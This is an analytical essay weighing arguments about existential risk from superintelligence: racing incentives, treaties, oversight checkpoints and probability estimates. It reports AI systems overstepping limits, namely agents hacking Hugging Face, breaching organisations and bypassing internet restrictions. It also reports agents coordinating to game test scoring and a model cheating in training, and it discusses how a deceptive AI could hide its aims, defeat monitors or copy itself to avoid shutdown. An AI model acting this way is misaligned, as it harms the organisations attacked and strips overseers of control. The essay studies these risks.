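Amodei objects that this is "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" with many hidden assumptions. One is that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models' behavior is messier than that. Training on human writing gives a model a wide range of humanlike characters, and later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from its goal alone.

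Amodei gives an example of how hard it is to predict the results of training. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. A general theory of incentives probably wouldn't have predicted the problem or the fix. The example supports Amodei's point, but it isn't very reassuring.

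Stewart replies that it is strange to demand proof. Nobody can observe a superintelligence in advance, so anyone who predicts its behaviour, including an optimist, needs a theory connecting it with existing systems. He also denies that pessimists think doom is inevitable. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he said. He thinks what matters is whether the risk is high enough to justify a change of course. He is right about doom overall, but Amodei's point about incentives concerns what training will produce, and Stewart's figure of more than 90 per cent for that needs stronger support than a plausible argument.

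Shapira replies that companies want AI to do work such as running a business, which requires being able to tell which plans are likely to succeed. Whether a plan would succeed depends on the world, whatever character developers have trained into the AI. He compares this ability to a car's engine and the AI's character to the steering. But a powerful car with good steering can be safe to drive, so the comparison allows that a powerful AI with a good character could be safe too. Shapira's argument shows that a superintelligence would know how to take power, which Amodei doesn't deny, but not that it would try to.

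In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei claims that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that AI will have a single narrow goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that power is as useful for a complicated set of goals as for a simple one. He expects the complicated psychology of current models to fall away as their limitations do. One commenter quotes Yudkowsky's similar claim that a superintelligence with a hundred simple goals would treat the world much as one whose only goal is making paperclips. The same commenter thinks pessimists are wrong to accuse Amodei of attacking a straw man, because their argument does end with a system that behaves as if it had a single narrow goal. The commenter thinks Amodei's mistake is to call this a hidden assumption, when pessimists have argued for it at length.

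Mowshowitz may be right about what happens as models improve, but he is guessing about systems that nobody has built, and a guess is not enough to justify near-certainty. Amodei's objection is therefore a good one against the claim that today's methods almost always lead to catastrophe. The risk remains, as he acknowledges. He writes that models develop all sorts of strange behaviours, some of which may be coherent, persistent and destructive as models become more capable. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players. He calls this danger "far from a certainty" but thinks reducing it is worth significant sacrifices.

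### Is superintelligence coming regardless?

Amodei comes much closer to treating the development of the technology itself as fixed. He wrote in January that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought AI probably became inevitable when people invented the transistor, or arguably when they learned to control fire.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the Mechanize founders who reject the evolution analogy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that the future course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic pressures. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than to a ship's captain. Ball's complaint about treating technical advance as a law of nature applies far better to these critics of pessimism than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to outlaw the advance.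 In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others, which is known as differential technology development.

People who think nobody can stop AI usually point to a race between developers. Amodei argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries stop, authoritarian states will carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with those states. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. These views can both be true, because each developer has a choice, but its best choice may be to race if the others are racing.

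In a simple example of this, two developers, A and B, must each race or hold back. A developer that races alone wins 10 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 10, for an expected payoff of 5. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower, more careful work, worth 8 to each. The table also gives the expected payoffs if racing by one or both developers brings a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, which counts as −30 for each. All the numbers are illustrative.

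| A's choice | B's choice | No risk of catastrophe (A, B) | 20% risk if anyone races (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Race | Hold back | 10, 0 | 2, −6 |
| Hold back | Race | 0, 10 | −6, 2 |
| Race | Race | 5, 5 | −2, −2 |

With no risk of catastrophe, A does better by racing, whether or not B races. A gets 10 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 5, although they would each have got 8 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

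If both developers believe in the 20 per cent risk, A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Racing alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, which is less than A gets if both hold back, so A should hold back if B does. But if B races, A faces the danger anyway and does better by racing too, getting −2 instead of −6. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to hold back.

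A person can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still have a reason to build it. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, but that description better fits the belief that a race is inevitable, because developers who expect one another to race will race. Developers must also share the fear of catastrophe for it to prevent a race. If developer B puts the risk below 5 per cent, B gains by racing even if developer A holds back, so A's caution will not stop B.

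On the pessimists' own estimates, racing offers almost no advantage. With a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, A's expected payoff is −28.25 if it joins B's race and −28.5 if it stays out. If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point, A does better to hold back whatever B does. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they call the competition a "suicide race", a phrase that Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* highlights. Governments would find it easier to agree to stop if they came to believe the strongest version of the pessimistic argument.

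Verification can help even when nobody fears catastrophe. If inspectors catch a developer racing in secret early enough for its rival to start racing too, the cheater's payoff might fall from 10 to 5. If they catch more than 40 per cent of cheaters, cheating is worth less on average than the 8 from mutual restraint, and each developer should hold back as long as the other does. Restraint is harder, though still possible, in the real race, which has more than two competitors, because each additional one may cheat or see little danger.

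### Have people given up profitable or powerful technologies before?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty phased out the chemicals responsible, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. It helped that industry could develop substitutes, that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and that richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected. In the 2010s, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed new emissions of one of the banned chemicals and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

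Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries forbid the practice, and his announcement did not start a race between states, although the technique costs far less than training a leading AI model. But holding back was fairly easy, because the procedure was dangerous and few parents needed it. American start-ups have since raised money for research toward heritable editing, so the restraint may not last.

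The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the clearest failure. It banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so one side held back while the other raced, as in the middle rows of the table. The United States lost little by this, partly because it still had nuclear weapons.

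These cases show that people don't always build and use whatever they can, but they are less help in predicting what will happen with AI. A treaty on AI should be easier to check than one on biological weapons, because training a leading model takes large data centres, a lot of electricity and specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But it would be harder to keep than the Montreal Protocol, because the rewards for cheating are much larger and nobody has a safe substitute to sell. Checking would become harder if better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

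Even a temporary halt could be useful, and AI companies did pause some training in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop superintelligence only until people know how to build it safely, though that may take a long time. Amodei could therefore be right that its creation became inevitable with the transistor and still be wrong that governments cannot affect the result. His own plan assumes that they can, since he wants export controls on chips to hold back autocracies for a few years and give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully.

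### Does near-certainty discourage action?

Pessimists who believe that policy can work may still persuade their audience to give up. Amodei thinks their tone has already done damage. He says that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and provoked a backlash that polarised the subject politically. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by political and economic interests, and on people who concluded that the warnings were overblown because no catastrophe had happened yet. Neither offers data that would show who is right.

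Stewart accepts that persuading people that nothing can be done would be self-fulfilling, but says this isn't the pessimists' message. He has felt some dread, and says that finding useful work helped. His experience is weak evidence, though, because people who concluded that the cause was hopeless are unlikely to be working for MIRI.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander observes that each camp thinks its own message is also better public relations. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful hedging and might act if someone put the case plainly. The attention Coxon's posts received suggests many people will at least read a blunt warning. But he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, not that it almost certainly would, and reading a post takes much less commitment than supporting a treaty.

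Research on health campaigns has found that frightening messages tend to change behaviour more when they also give the audience something effective to do. If the same is true of AI, a claim of near-certain catastrophe need not discourage people who think a halt is possible, though it may well draw people away from the smaller safety measures that moderates favour. The people with most reason to give up are those who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would very likely cause catastrophe, and with Amodei that nobody can stop its development.

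## Would people notice and correct the danger in time?

Cars, planes and electricity were more dangerous when they were new. Engineers made them safer by seeing what went wrong in use and fixing it in the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only "one try" at superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to repair it.

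Barnett and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if AI jumps straight from harmless to all-powerful. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to go through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect people to use that period to find and fix problems. Similarly, they argue that if people engineered their descendants to be smarter, after many generations those descendants could be able to defeat everyone else, but people could learn from the many generations in between.

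Microsoft is a good example of power coming in degrees, but it is less reassuring about how quickly problems get corrected. The US government brought an antitrust case against it in 1998 that took more than three years to reach a settlement, even though Microsoft consists of people who can resign, talk to journalists or testify in court. AI companies replace their best models every few months, whereas human generations take decades, so the comparison with genetic engineering also suggests far more time than developers are likely to have.

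### Would slow adoption leave time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people may have time to correct the danger because AI changes the world only after people turn new capabilities into applications and then adopt them, and each stage can only happen so fast. Hospitals and power companies don't give important decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones. A system that badly misread its instructions would therefore usually be exposed on a minor task, where its mistakes would do little harm.

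They also want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks whose exact form nobody can predict. Measures such as better cyber defences and incident reporting systems would help against both criminals using AI and an AI acting by itself, so governments can pay for them without first agreeing on how likely superintelligence is. Pessimists have no reason to oppose these measures, but they doubt that any defence people can build now would hold against a superintelligence.

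The argument that people would have time to correct the danger depends on AI needing lessons from actual use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars, which have a history of about 20 years and go through painstaking field trials, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. AI research may be more like chess than driving, since much of it happens on a company's own computers and gives results within hours or days.

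A model can also do damage before anyone adopts it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity test, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case that AI will take a long time to run the economy than that developers will have a long time to correct it.

### The checkpoints argument

Some critics list the decisions people would have to get wrong before a superintelligence could kill them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

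1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they create a fully automated economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare, and whether they can shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

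The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making good decisions at these points. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that until the economy is fully automated, a superintelligence would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve people. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

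Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be checkpoints but reject the third premise for checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could make money in financial markets, persuade people to help it and break into networks. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, so it could copy itself elsewhere beforehand.

Stopping a dangerous system before anyone builds it seems more promising than stopping it afterwards, but only if people recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. New abilities sometimes surprise developers, and tools for studying how a model works internally can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Companies also have a financial motive to play down a danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

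Swoboda and colleagues assess the later checkpoints too quickly. They start from a definition of superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, then infer that it could get round each obstacle. But a clever system's success also depends on the obstacles. Governments can decide today to keep AI out of nuclear command, or to make sure engineers can run power stations by hand, and those decisions might still matter later.

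A larger problem is that critics who make this argument conclude only that people *can* prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and their policy is more or less not to build such an AI. To answer them, a critic has to show that people probably will intervene in time, despite the pressure of the race to build AI.

### Does "one try" require a sudden leap?

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on AI moving rapidly from below human ability to far above it, yet give this idea only two sentences in their introduction. If progress is continuous, she writes, people have more than one chance, even if it is fairly fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there.

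Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that in the book's main scenario, the AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't need runaway self-improvement. In their online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible ones.

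Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help them deflect it, but they still get only one attempt, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Similarly, experience with weaker AI could improve the odds without providing a second chance. Harms also objects to Collier's claim that the pessimists consider current research irrelevant, because he thinks they consider it insufficient.

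Collier replied in a comment under his post. She conceded that she had been wrong to treat an intelligence explosion as central to the book, but still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. In the book, Sable finds its plan during a single night of thinking, after a new technical advance. She asked why lessons from earlier models would be no help in containing Sable if its abilities were only stronger versions of theirs. She said she would agree with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of death, but objected to the claim that nothing anyone plans to do can work.

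Harms is right that slow progress doesn't allow a second attempt after a fatal failure, but we can infer little from this about the chance of success. A surgeon gets one attempt at removing each patient's appendix and nearly always succeeds, because earlier patients' appendixes were much the same. Having one try makes failure nearly certain only if the first AI system able to defeat humanity is very different from every system that people have practised on. Kraus similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect so large a difference. He suggests that they may be thinking of how far human intelligence surpassed chimpanzees' once human brains had grown several times larger.

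Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI progress. In *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, they say that this "would very likely be catastrophic" because AI would keep improving and people could not keep up indefinitely. AI systems would gain more and more power, until some group of them could take the planet's resources for themselves. This is a good reason to think that slow progress doesn't remove the danger, but it assumes that people will not have learned to align AI by then, which Collier disputes.

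Gradual progress has a disadvantage too. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a particle collider or the first atomic bomb had a clear moment of possible danger, when someone switched it on or set it off. When AI capabilities rise slowly, researchers may take each small step without carefully considering the risk, because no single step seems dangerous enough to make them stop.

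### What changes when a system could win?

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the book's supplement, is the pessimists' fullest defence of "one try". It gives the example of testing whether your co-worker Bob would abuse his power as dictator of your country by first making him pretend dictator of your town. This is a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament.

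Developers might try to fool an AI into thinking that it could take over, then train it to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a system would be less capable than one that could see through the trick. They also consider reading an AI's internal states to predict what it would do with real power. They argue that this would require a theory of how AI minds work, which nobody could have tested on a superintelligence. Even a successful theory can fail in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries but gives wrong answers close to the speed of light, and the early signs that it was flawed were small, such as a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit.

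A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that the conditions differ but says they may be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Unlike that machine, though, an AI with hidden aims would have a reason to behave differently once it could win. The difficulty is therefore greatest for systems that already hide bad goals, and it gives much less reason to expect trouble from a system whose good behaviour was sincere all along.

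People who are much less certain of catastrophe also worry about the transition from AI that is less powerful than humans to AI that is more powerful. Amodei, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks problems are especially likely at that point because AI then has many more ways to act, including hiding what it does. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. If so, successful oversight of models up to then is weak evidence that people could oversee systems whose work is too complex for them to follow.

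An AI's chance of successfully taking over might rise gradually from one model to the next. Suppose that four successive models would have a 1, 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. A patient AI would wait until its chance was 90 per cent, and people would get no warning. But a company might replace the second model within months. If that model wanted something its successors wouldn't want, it might have to act before it was replaced, and nine times out of ten people would see the attempt fail. A misaligned AI that expected its successors to share its aims could still wait. Some warning is therefore fairly likely, but people can't count on it.

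Yudkowsky and Soares also argue by analogy that if people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once they were mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They add that real AI systems became more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them.

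Chimpanzees would have been a better example than dragons because they are real. Many are gentle when young and dangerous as adults, even when people have raised them with affection. But people learned this from chimpanzees that attacked their owners, which is the kind of learning Barnett and colleagues have in mind. The dragon analogy assumes that upbringing won't change what the dragons want and that all of them will wait. GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction, so some of the improvement since then comes from models better understanding what people ask, which doesn't require them to care more about people.

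### Five checks and one common cause

Developers can examine a model's internal workings, search its behaviour for deception, restrict its access to other computers, monitor it with other AI systems and have outsiders evaluate it, so they don't have to rely on one test. If each of these five checks catches a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent.

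Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something disables all five checks at once. For example, the model might recognise every test, or a company might skip the checks because a rival was about to release a product. The chance of missing the danger becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024, or about 10 per cent, which is more than 40 times as high as without a common cause. A sixth check of the same quality would reduce this only from 10.2 to 10.1 per cent. Cutting the chance of a common cause from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce it to about 1.2 per cent.

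In this example, the checks would miss 95 per cent of dangerous models only if there were about a 95 per cent chance that a common cause made them all fail together. The pessimists' arguments about hidden aims make such a failure plausible, but they don't show that it is nearly certain. For the checks to miss less than 1 per cent, the chance of a common cause would have to be below about 0.8 per cent, and nobody has evidence for that much confidence either.

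A researcher at Anthropic defends a similar approach, called "bumpers". The researcher hopes developers can set up half a dozen or so bumpers that none of the models in question can subvert all at once. The researcher admits that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that using the same tests many times creates a pressure that undermines those tests.

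Trial and error works much better for developers who already have a good training method than for those who depend on testing to make up for a bad one. Suppose that nine in ten versions of a model are misaligned, and that a test catches nine in ten of those and passes every aligned one. Out of 100 versions, 10 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass. If developers keep trying new versions until one passes, the chance that it is misaligned is 47 per cent. If only one version in ten were misaligned, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

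### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Several AI systems acted without authorisation in 2026, which partly tests whether people notice and respond. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

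METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the attack separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked. This counts against plans in which AI systems guard one another, since having many agents gives little protection if they cooperate.

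On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of some of the breaches more than three months after they happened. In September, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported a fourth hacking incident.

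Both companies reacted by pausing some of their work. OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on the model's most dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

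On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), treats this incident as the trigger. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

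OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Much in this record supports critics of the pessimistic argument. The failures happened while the systems were too weak to take over, outsiders investigated, and companies stopped profitable work. Testing revealed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access to the model. Swoboda and colleagues had argued that companies which wouldn't pause in 2023 were unlikely to act responsibly when more was at stake. By 2026 far more money was at stake, and two of the leading companies did pause some of their work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", which Kraus calls a sweeping statement that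 would need its own book to assess. The reaction to these shocks was at least faster than their remark suggests.

Pessimists can reply that the companies restarted quickly and then had another failure. Pauses at one company also didn't stop the others. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the following week. The newer OpenAI model didn't look easier to control, either. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill at completing attacks, which also makes misbehaviour more dangerous.

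The record suggests that people won't ignore every warning sign. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch a system trying to deceive them, because we know only about the failures that somebody found. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, yet OpenAI still took a week after the attack ended to identify the agents as its own. That delay was survivable with the agents of 2026, but it might be far too long with a system that could copy itself widely or disable its monitors in a few hours.

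## Does breaking the argument into steps make catastrophe unlikely?

For a superintelligence to destroy humanity, someone must build it, its goals must conflict with human survival, people must fail to stop it, and it must win. Critics argue that since each of these steps is uncertain, they are unlikely to all happen. If there are five steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about one in three. A person can therefore find every step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false.

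The rule for combining steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Each further step adds a factor that takes all the earlier steps as given. The rule holds even when the steps influence one another. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a rainy day is followed by another three times in four. The chance of rain on two days running is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent, but someone who forgets that rain tends to persist will multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 25 per cent.

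Nobody disputes the rule. People disagree about the numbers to put into it, and about whether catastrophe really needs every step on the list.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that any earlier premises were true.

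| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
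| 5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Modest changes to the probabilities can double the result. For example, raising the third premise's probability from 40 to 60 per cent and the fifth's from 40 to 55 gives 10.6 per cent.

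Nearly half of the original reduction comes from the first two premises, which concern whether anyone will have the means and motive to build such systems by 2070. If both are true, the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10 per cent. This number is fairer to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's, because their claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. However, Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent.

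In an appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises: people can affordably build advanced AI systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and the dangerous ones end up disempowering humanity. Using fewer steps didn't raise his estimate, which was again about 5 per cent, though he admitted that this was a weak check because he had become used to thinking in six. In his comments on the report, Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent for three similar premises, which multiply to 77 per cent, so breaking the argument into steps doesn't guarantee a low answer.

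### How a reviewer got 2.6 per cent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimated how likely each was to succeed if all the earlier ones failed.

| What prevents catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
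| 2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| 3. Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4. People catch dangerous systems, shut them down and ban more | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog still calls this risk insane, and thinks a reader is much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. He also gives a separate 8 per cent chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI. He disputes that catastrophe is nearly certain, but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the world should do far more to prevent it.

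### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this style of estimate is unreliable and named the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2 per cent.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 75 per cent, and he went on to win. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopaedia entry on the idea, blames several habits:

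- People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. A Trump who had won the early contests was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was picturing in August.
- They treat optional stages as necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, and Trump had enough delegates to avoid one.
- They avoid extreme numbers. A 90 per cent chance sounds overconfident, so they say 60 or 70, and with enough stages this makes anything look improbable.

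Arbital adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky's advice is to give up the method altogether.

This goes too far. Arbital itself allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. If we keep Silver's even odds for each of the first four stages but give Trump a 75 per cent chance of passing the last two together, his overall chance rises from 1.6 to 4.7 per cent, which is three times higher but still low. We also can't tell from one famous failure how often people who multiply stages get the answer wrong, because people rarely retell the cases in which the long shot lost.

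Carlsmith met the same objection when he circulated his report. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that Carlsmith's 5 per cent covered only scenarios in which all six premises hold, but that Carlsmith also treated it as roughly the total risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI. In his replies, Carlsmith accepted that multiple-stage fallacies were a real concern, but thought that refusing to split a claim into parts could hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold. He also conceded that his shorter version of the argument didn't address the possibility that the conclusion is true even if some premises are false.

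### The reply, stage by stage

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had explicitly assumed that the earlier stages had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms, the MIRI researcher who had answered Collier, replied that saying you have conditioned on the earlier stages isn't the same as doing it.

Harms objects in particular to the reviewer's appeal to "the outside view on each step", meaning an estimate that sets aside the details of the case. He shows that the same method can make catastrophe look likely. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each one. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think 99 per cent a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving that year, and the same for every other year. But 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37, which leaves about a 63 per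 cent chance of doom.

He then takes the five stages in order.

**Nobody builds it (10 per cent).** Harms asked what period the 10 per cent estimate covered, and the answer was the whole future until some very distant date. He finds it strange to think AI might stay near the level of ChatGPT for centuries. But the estimate also includes a worldwide ban, which MIRI is asking for. Surviving because of a ban would not be evidence against the claim that building superintelligence would be fatal.

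**Ordinary training works (70 per cent).** The review relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Harms puts the chance that developers will make meaningful use of this method for a superintelligence at less than 70 per cent, even before considering whether it works. He also thinks it rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear, so a model trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. Harms later added that much of his section on this step may not address the review's actual claim, because a reader had told him that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant present alignment methods in general. Bentham's Bulldog also qualified his review's description of existing models as nice and friendly, telling Harms that it was more that they "weren't agentic".

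**Better methods work (70 per cent).** Harms accuses the reviewer of counting the same evidence twice. This stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet the review's reasons for hope include directing a model's drives by reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. Harms also asks why the second and third stages are separate. Together they give a 91 per cent chance that alignment succeeds, and it has to succeed in time and in every AI that matters.

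The review also expresses hope that AI systems will help with the research. Harms answers with an argument from Yudkowsky, who says people have disagreed for years about whether he or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher, is right about alignment, even though both are human and, as far as he knows, honest. Yudkowsky argues that a plan from an AI that might be lying would be harder to check.

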